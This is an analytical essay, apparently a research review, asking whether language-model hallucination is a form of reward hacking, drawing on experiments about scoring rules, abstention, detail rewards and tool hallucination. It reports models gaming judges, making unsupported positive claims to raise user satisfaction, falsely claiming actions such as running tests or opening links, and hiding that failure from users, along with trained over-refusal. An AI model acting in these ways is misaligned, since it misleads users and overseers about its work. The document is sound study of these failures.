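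Wahi adopts the hypothesis but cautions that compression alone doesn't prove hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve everything needed to rank the answers to a particular task. The harm comes from omitted or misvalued information that optimisation can exploit. A rising score with falling task quality is a warning sign, but hacking can also leave quality unchanged. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision in finding defects stayed the same.

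*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is "formally isomorphic" to sycophancy, meaning that the same mathematics describes both. Sycophancy substitutes agreement for honesty, and hallucination substitutes fluency or confidence for accuracy. But the result assumes an agent that treats the proxy and the goal as a single quality, and the mathematics can't establish that actual language models do this. The paper also limits its definition of hallucination to false statements made with high confidence.

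Reward hacking may not have a single mechanism either. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, fitting visible tests, tampering with the environment and neglecting unmeasured qualities, and it advises against combining them into one rate. Classifying hallucination as a kind of reward hacking would group one mixed category under another.

### Next-word prediction as a proxy for truth

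If next-word prediction itself counted as the flawed score, any hallucination that results from pre-training would be proxy optimisation by definition.

The results on these marks are mixed. The first mark is present because the prediction loss differs from truth. The second can be tested with a birthday that the training text gives and the model doesn't know. If the model gives all 365 dates equal probability, the loss on the date is ln 365, or about 5.90. If it instead puts half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss rises to about 6.59. The loss therefore favours spreading probability over dates rather than abstaining.

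When a model lacks information about a date, its loss is lower if it spreads its probability across the possible dates than if it confidently favours a false one. Putting half the probability on one wrong date and spreading the rest over the other 364 gives a loss of about 6.59. A false statement appears when the system draws one date and presents it as an answer.

The third mark is harder to find. Under the statistical account of birthday errors, repeating a fact in the training text should make mistakes about it rarer, so better prediction brings the model closer to the truth. Learned falsehoods, such as the claim about Edison and the light bulb, are an exception, because lowering the loss makes them more likely and correcting the text should make them less likely. They plausibly have all four marks, but that doesn't justify applying the label to every hallucination.

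The broad definition covers the invented birthday, the false claim about Edison and the true addition about Merck without requiring a separate reward for each. But it also covers correct answers, since the same training teaches a model that the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019. It also removes the distinction between exploiting the loss and being unable to do better. The trigram model incurs a higher loss when it writes "his mind" for "her mind", but it can't do better. If that error counts as exploiting the loss, the term no longer helps predict which errors a change of score would reduce.

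### Noise in a score and exploitation of it

Part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a measure and a goal. The examples of answer length below come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

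| Variant | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selection favours noise as well as quality | Some top-rated answers are there because the rater made a lucky mistake |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship fails | Longer answers were better in the training data, but very long ones are not |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, despite their correlation | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
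| Adversarial | Another agent's goals distort the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty for dead ones |

Only the adversarial variant involves an agent with goals of its own, which is another reason not to make intent a general requirement. The regressional variant is the hardest to count as exploitation. Suppose the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus independent noise *Z*, all with a mean of zero. If both *G* and *Z* are normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with score *m* is

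E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* · Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*Z*)).

With equal variances, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. High scores overstate quality, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. These views are compatible, since correcting an estimate doesn't make the measure exact.

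Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a different pattern when they optimised language models against learned rewards. A large reward model supplied the "gold" scores that stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. For selection among several outputs, they fitted the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

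where *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from its original distribution. This curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Noise of the simple kind above can't produce the fall, and they expected extremal effects to be mainly responsible.

A fall still doesn't prove that outputs exploited a systematic flaw. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that heavy optimisation can harm the goal, rather than merely stop helping, when very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are common enough. A better check is to rescore the outputs with an independent judge. An invented claim that won through a random scoring mistake should lose its advantage, while one that won because judges generally prefer confident answers should keep it if the new judge shares that preference. Only the second case meets the requirement of a higher expected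 score.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which responds to an earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that any natural definition that includes the regressional variant becomes very broad. The objection also applies to hallucination. A score with random errors will sometimes reward a false answer, but calling every such case proxy optimisation would obscure the difference between random errors and a bias that training can exploit.

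### Confessions of hallucination and reward hacking

OpenAI researchers examined several kinds of failure with one method. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, so admitting a hack doesn't reduce the reward the hack earned.

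OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model failed. It would be about 9% if the model failed in half of all cases, and 44% if it failed in a tenth.

The published accounts allow only a rough comparison of how often the model confessed to hallucination and to hacking. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests. Five of the 12 concerned hallucination, so it must have reached that level in at least four of those five. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) reports a rate of nearly 90% in some hacking tests. These figures don't establish that hacking was easier to confess, because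 the rates in the hallucination tests could also have been as high as 90%.

A better reason to expect a difference is that Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the original error came from genuine confusion than when the misbehaviour was what they call "intentional". A model can point to the line of code it used to hack a test, but it may have no sign that a birthday it invented is wrong. Hallucinations should therefore be harder to confess when the model can't detect them, regardless of what score encouraged the guess.

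The method also can't show that the failures share a cause, because detecting two kinds of error in the same way doesn't mean that one explains the other. Confessions reveal errors after the answer and, as OpenAI acknowledges, don't prevent them. To connect hallucination with reward hacking, researchers would have to change the reward for the main answer and see whether both became rarer.

Confessions can still help separate a lack of information from an inability to do the task. In the word-count experiment, the same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they eventually reported nearly all of the model's failures. They also remained accurate when the model had complied, so it wasn't reporting a failure every time. The model could apparently detect that a sentence labelled "(12)" had the wrong length, even if it couldn't reliably write one with 12 words.

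## Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat assistants what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund. All three were wrong, and "I don't know" would have been a better reply.

A false answer like this needs two explanations. The model lacks the fact, so any answer it gives will probably be wrong. It also answers when it could have abstained, and a scoring rule can influence that without changing what the model has learned.

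### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for an error. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If errors carry no penalty, a model that is 60% likely to be right should answer, because it can expect 0.6 points from doing so. With a penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 75% and the model's expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should abstain. A test can create the same incentive by giving 0 points for an error and *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining, which is 0.75 points when *L* is 3. Kalai and colleagues trace the rule to work by Chow in 1970.

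When *L* is zero, the threshold is zero too. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test marks every answer right or wrong and gives nothing for abstaining, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model's beliefs. For example, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give practically no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

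### The SimpleQA experiment

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave them to two OpenAI models, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
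| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

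The change in GPT-5-mini is more revealing. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by less than 6 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so it had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong. Its error rate more than tripled with no change to its weights, so a model's tendency to answer can vary a great deal while its knowledge stays the same.

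In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked whether a developer who looks at scores would adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The researchers tried this check on four frontier models, again with the scoring rule stated in the question (an "open rubric") and without it (a "closed rubric"). The table shows each model's average score before and after adding the check.

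| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty of 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

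With no penalty, the score equals the accuracy, and the error rate is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1. Under closed rubrics, the check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, and Claude's from 30% to 20%. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who compared only accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the check improved every score.

The open rubric explains less of this reversal than it appears to. With a penalty of 1, the check helped whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Under the open rubric with no penalty, the model was told to guess and had no reason to abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. The improvement in that column therefore doesn't come from abstaining.

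Stating the rule changed how the models behaved. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty. But the models still answered too readily. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

### Training on correct answers alone

The experiments so far tested models that had already been trained. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether training itself produces guessing. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. But every problem had an answer, and only correct answers were rewarded, so the models never received a reward for abstaining.

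The researchers then tested the models on problems that lacked information needed to solve them. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. Training mostly removed a tendency that was already weak, since average refusal rates on the unanswerable sets started between 0 and 20%.

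In another run, Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The Qwen model then refused 85% of the time on the same test, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 79% of the time. A small mathematics model reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points. On factual questions that nobody can answer, the Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. But the answerable test questions covered only mathematics, so the model may also have begun to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

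A mathematics problem with a missing condition also differs from a forgotten birthday, since the gap is in the question and not in the model's memory. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to the birthday case. They trained two models on factual questions with two different rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other differed only in giving 0 for an abstention, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being correct. The table gives percentages averaged over four sets of questions, with no documents supplied.

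| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, abstaining scored 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, abstaining scored as an error | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, abstaining scored 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

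The training method explains how abstention can disappear even though the first reward treats abstentions and errors alike. It samples several responses to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one of four responses is correct, one is an abstention and two are wrong. Under the first reward the average is −0.5, so the correct answer is 1.5 above it and the other three are 0.5 below. Training favours answering because only an answer can be correct, although it never directly favours a wrong answer over an abstention. The habit of answering presumably carries over to questions about which the model knows nothing. Under the second reward the average is −0.25, so the abstention is above it and the errors are well below.

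Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while Llama answered questions using retrieved documents. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 50.5%, mostly in the last step. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in other models and datasets.

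A reward for accuracy doesn't always increase errors, however. When Llama had retrieved documents, the first reward again removed almost all of its abstentions, but its average error rate fell from 54.1% to 47.7% because it gave many more correct answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examined the public training stages of the open model OLMo 3 7B. Preference training increased both refusals and supported claims, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then raised the share of claims that were supported. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model more honest on easy questions about dates and periods, but on hard ones the model abstained less and answered more unanswerable questions.

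### Why a penalty can miss its threshold

The formula *L*/(1 + *L*) describes an ideal test-taker, but a model trained in small steps can behave differently. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general readiness to answer. When easy and hard questions share the part of the model that controls this readiness, the model can stop answering both.

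Recovery is slow because the model has to answer to learn that answering brings reward. If it answers with probability *a*, the strength of the correction is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers one question in a hundred. The usual safeguard, a term in training that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, weakens by the same factor. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, which would look like progress to a developer watching it.

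Che and colleagues also found that a common way of normalising rewards can remove the effect of the penalty's size. When the model answers so rarely that a group of responses contains at most one answer, dividing by the group's spread leaves only the sign of that answer's reward. A penalty of 4.5 should set the confidence threshold for answering at 82%, but training then moves it to 50%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also found that whether a model keeps answering can depend on its overall success rate. They trained a small model on school mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Before training, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so it should keep answering if 0.7 times the reward for a correct answer exceeds the reward for "I don't know". In every run that met this condition, the model still answered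 more than 20% of the problems at the end of training. In runs that fell far enough short of it, the model ended up answering 20% or fewer.

So there is a reasonable case for training on accuracy alone. If all of a model's attempts at a hard problem fail, an accuracy reward scores wrong answers and abstentions equally, so it doesn't push the model towards either. An error penalty pushes the model towards abstaining, perhaps before it has learned to solve such problems. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) therefore treats the decision to withhold an answer as a separate step at deployment.

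Fixed penalties are also inflexible. *TIAR* (2026) points out that Wei's second reward sets the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a developer for whom errors matter more or less generally has to retrain the model or choose another. An open rubric avoids this if the model can follow it.

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question in training and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Besides a reward for correctness, it receives

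1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected value is highest at *c* = 0.6, so honest reporting pays. The application can then withhold answers below whatever threshold suits it. It does have to act on the number, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

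### The missing fact and the decision to answer

A model's error rate depends on both how often it answers and how often its answers are wrong. Before Wei and colleagues trained it, Llama answered about 85% of the closed-book questions, and 62% of its answers were wrong. Training with the first reward raised the share it answered to 100%, while the share of answers that were wrong barely changed, at 63%. The error rate rose by 10 points, almost entirely because the model answered more often. The second reward cut the share it answered to about 52% and the share of answers that were wrong to 40%, while accuracy fell by only one point. The model had evidently learned to abstain mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

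Those 10 points show all four signs of proxy optimisation. Accuracy was used as a proxy for usefulness, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining, training on accuracy made errors more common, and a different score made them less common. The comparison is unusually clean because the model, questions and training method were the same.

Llama's error rate was already 53% before training with Wei's first reward, so that reward can't have caused those errors. The second reward still removed more than half of them, so a successful remedy isn't enough to show that proxy optimisation was the cause. Earlier stages of training may also have rewarded guessing, but the experiment doesn't test that.

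An accuracy score also doesn't explain the content of a false answer. If 10 September and 11 September are both wrong, both get zero, so the particular date has to come from the model's own associations. This changes when the scorer makes mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Qwen student model received 0.85 points for "I don't know" whether it was scored with an answer key or by a lenient language model. With the answer key, it abstained on 38% of questions and was wrong on 16%. With the lenient judge, it abstained on 17% and was wrong on 33%. The judge gave some false answers full credit, so it could reward particular falsehoods as well as the decision to answer. A second student model did about equally well with the answer key and with one of the judges, so the effect depends on the combination of student and judge.

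### Base models, leaderboards and users

Base models fabricate answers before anyone rewards them for accuracy, so the scoring rule can't be the origin of all such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing only for the errors' persistence. Later training can still add to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B through its training stages and found 13.7 times as many confident errors at the end as in the base model, and 37% more than before the final stage of reinforcement learning. But a base model that spreads its probability over many possible answers makes few confident errors even if it is usually wrong, so some of the increase may reflect greater confidence rather than more false answers.

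A leaderboard is not a training reward, and in their account for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers use scores to choose data, methods and models, and so select for guessing. The consistency check shows how this could happen, since the version with fewer errors scores lower on accuracy. But it doesn't show how often developers choose the more accurate version, and OpenAI provides a counterexample. It released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini (22% against 24%) but also a lower error rate (26% against 75%).

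The objection is weaker against reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes, where the training reward can follow the same rule as the benchmark. The experiments by Shi and Wei show directly what such a reward can do, but they used small open models, so they can't establish how much of the guessing in commercial assistants it causes.

Some users prefer a guess to no answer, which complicates the argument. If someone wants ideas for what an unfamiliar acronym might mean, a wrong suggestion does little harm, and a score that rewards guessing may match the goal fairly well. If someone asks for the load limit of a lift, the model should be much more confident before it answers. Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely say how confident it should be, so a model that follows open rubrics perfectly would still have to infer from an ordinary question how much an error would matter.

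A preference for answers also doesn't require the model to present a guess as fact. "I'm not sure, but it may be 2019" gives the user something to check, but scoring that allows only correct, wrong and abstaining can't properly classify it. A bare "I don't know" can be unhelpful too, and rewarding the phrase alone would create another crude proxy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore also assesses what the model writes after declining, such as an explanation of which information is missing.

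## Unsupported additions, invented actions and contradictions under reward

A model answering a factual question in one line chooses once between answering and abstaining, but when writing a biography it makes a similar choice about every detail. A score that favours detailed answers can therefore reward guessing many times in one response.

Researchers can look for the four marks of proxy optimisation in these errors too. However, experiments on rewards for detail have often used closed-book tasks, where there is no source to add to, so their results are only indirect evidence about unsupported additions.

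### Detail as a proxy for helpfulness

Preference training tends to make responses longer. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew steadily longer during training and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement. Raters often find complex answers hard to judge, so length can sway them.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured how this affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on 3,200 responses written by people. The model then produced several responses to each of about 20,000 further instructions and rated them for how well they followed the instruction. Finally, the researchers trained it on pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-rated response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

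A judge model preferred the result to the earlier version on 73% of general instructions. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per response before and after DPO, as counted by an automatic fact-checker.

| Questions | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Wrong share of the net increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 70% |
| Fact-seeking instructions | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 47% |
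| Mixed knowledge questions | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 13% |

Responses became more detailed on all three sets, but the biographies were the only set where most of the added detail was wrong. So the same reward can do a lot of harm or very little, probably depending on how much the model knows about the subject. The trained model's biography of Marianne McAndrew, whose name is rare in text, was detailed but had many errors. Its biography of Ji Sung, a much more common name, was also detailed but mostly correct.

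Biographies contained more errors after DPO mostly because they were longer. Before DPO, 56% of the claims were wrong. At that rate, the longer biographies would have contained about 33.3 wrong claims each, so length accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.2 extra errors per biography. The rest came from a small increase in the share of claims that were wrong.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the training with additional pairs for instructions that called for facts. In these pairs, the preferred response had the larger share of correct claims. Wrong claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 30.3, while correct claims fell only from 24.6 to 23.7, and a judge rated the two models about equally helpful. This is good evidence that the original ratings caused some of the errors. The growth in length suggests that the ratings favoured longer answers over honest shorter ones, but Lin and colleagues don't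 report how the rater scored padded and unpadded versions of the same biography. The ratings also can't explain the 26.8 wrong claims in the average biography before DPO.

One of their pilot experiments fits proxy optimisation less well. They trained a smaller Llama model on pairs of biographies in which the preferred one came from a version of the model that could consult documents. These preferred biographies were more accurate than the model's own (55% against 39%). Yet after training, the number of wrong claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9 when the model wrote without documents. The training apparently taught it to write in more detail than its own knowledge could support. The XSum summarisers may have learned to add details in much the same way.

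### Rewarding the share of true claims

If rewarding detail produces errors, developers could reward accuracy instead. The obvious danger is that a response with one correct claim is as precise as a response with fifty correct claims and no errors. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined three scores:

R = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*.

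Here *T* is the number of factual claims in a response, and *F* is the number that a checking program can support from web searches. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance, respectively. The table shows the results of training Llama 3.1 8B with different weights, averaged over six sets of closed-book questions. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a separate judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

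| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

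The last two rows isolate the effect of rewarding detail. With ten times the weight on detail, the model made about a third more unsupported claims per response, but the share of claims that were supported hardly changed. This agrees with the result from the biographies, where longer answers had more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone leads to short answers, but in this experiment the number of supported claims rose. The "+ 1" in the formula may be the reason, because an answer whose only claim is correct earns just 0.5 points, while one with ten correct claims out of ten earns 0.91. In an earlier stage of training, the researchers sampled ten responses to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. However, worked examples in the prompt had guided those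 responses and may also have made them shorter.

The main problem with the precision reward was irrelevant answers. In an early experiment that also rewarded detail, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores very well on precision and detail but hardly addresses the question.

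This is a clear case of proxy optimisation that reduced hallucination. The precision reward more than halved the number of unsupported claims but made responses less useful, so a flawed score can push a model towards true statements that the user didn't ask for. These measurements depend on automatic checkers, and no human verified the claims. Chen and colleagues did use different models for training and for the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one checker's quirks.

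Other researchers also combine several scores so that a model can't do well by exploiting just one. For example, the reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines factuality with a preference score for general quality and a length penalty.

### When the source is silent

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about additions, because its models had a source. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In the experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant with a table of features for three products. The user sees only the prices and wants a particular feature, such as 5G support.

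The researchers took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. The scenario's table listed the cheapest product as having the feature in one version, listed it as lacking the feature in another, and had no entry for the feature in the third. They ran Llama 3 8B on these scenarios before and after preference training for user satisfaction, and another language model classified what each response claimed. The table below shows the percentages before and after training.

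| Entry in the table | Claims the product has it | Expresses uncertainty | Claims the product lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| No entry | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

When the table has no entry for a feature, any definite claim about it is an unsupported addition. Claims that the product has the feature became four times as common, while claims that it lacks the feature became rarer. This suggests that the reward favoured positive claims in particular, because training that simply made the model guess more readily should have increased both.

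Training on user satisfaction, a proxy for good advice, clearly made these additions more common. Users had no way to check the answers, and the share of responses with a top rating also rose, to more than 80%, so it is very plausible that a false "yes" was rated higher than an honest "I don't know". Liang and colleagues don't test a different reward in this experiment. The natural comparison would be to train the same model on ratings from people who can see the table, or who rate the advice after they learn what they bought. Several of the same researchers explored training with simulated hindsight in an earlier paper.

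They also counted "unverified claims", meaning confident statements without evidence. After training, these rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but only by about 9% and 4% on two other sets of prompts. Human annotators agreed poorly on such categories (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18), so the counts of definite claims in the table are more reliable.

Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true. An assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Liang and colleagues estimated that such statements reduced the benefit users got from their choices by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. A check for only unsupported or false claims would miss this effect.

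### Actions that never happened

Some false claims are about the model's own work. An assistant may report that it ran a program, opened a web page or checked a reference when it didn't. The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open web addresses, but it didn't tell the user. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce examined a pre-release version of o3, a later OpenAI model, and in one case the model claimed to have a laptop.

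The source for a model's claims about its own actions is the transcript, which records the tools the model had, the calls it made and the results that came back. Suppose a model reports that all the tests passed, but the transcript contains no test run. If the transcript is a complete log, a call that isn't in it didn't take place, so the report contradicts its source and is also false about the world. If the log is incomplete, the report is only an unsupported addition. It would be artificial to treat a news article like a complete log and count everything it leaves out as false.

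A call to a tool that doesn't exist is a slightly different error. It conflicts with the list of available tools, even if the model never says anything false about having used one. Using a real but unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, is a poor choice of action, but the call appears in the log and the model need not have made a false claim.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models for these last two errors. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with the right tool, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. They used a language model to judge whether each response invented a tool or misused the one supplied.

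They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first. The data, reward function and settings were otherwise the same. The table shows the percentage of responses with a tool hallucination and the reward on the training task.

| Training | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available | Task reward |
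| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Direct calls | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before calls | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the increase more to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. That may be right, but the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, so reasoning isn't the only difference between the two trained models. It would be fairer to compare versions that had reached the same task reward.

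Two further results suggest that reasoning plays some part. When the researchers trained the same model on school mathematics, which involves no tools, both rates of tool hallucination also rose. They then tested Qwen3 models, whose written reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on in the 8-billion-parameter model raised errors with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four responses. This comparison involved no further training, so a new reward can't explain the increase.

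The wording of the requests probably contributed to the high rates without tools. Many named the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", so a model that tried to call it was also accepting the user's false premise. But the trained and untrained models received the same requests, so the wording alone can't explain the rise from 34.8% to 90.2%.

These results show that training on a task score can make invented calls more common. The errors appeared in tests that were not part of the reward, so the results don't show that an invented call ever scored higher than an honest refusal. The model may have learned a habit that is rewarded when the right tool is available, then applied it when the tool was missing. Similarly, after training on solvable mathematics problems, models tried to answer unsolvable ones.

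Yin and colleagues partly reversed the effect by training the model further on pairs that favoured admitting a tool was missing and pairs that favoured using a tool when it was there. Errors fell from 90.2% to 55.8% without tools and from 100% to 71.4% with an irrelevant tool, but the task reward dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model not to use unlisted tools had almost no effect. Because the extra training came after the original training, it doesn't show what would have happened under a different reward from the start. Researchers could test this by adding tasks with missing tools to the original training and rewarding an honest admission in one run but not in another.

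The researchers also looked for changes inside the model after the mathematics training. Its internal vectors for tool requests had changed much more than those for mathematics problems. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a causal explanation, and a large change in the vectors could accompany many kinds of altered behaviour.

### Why a reward might favour a false report

Invented reports of past actions need a separate explanation, because a model can write one without calling any tool. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward for correct final answers often favours invented working, because inventing it can be easier or more reliable than deriving the answer.

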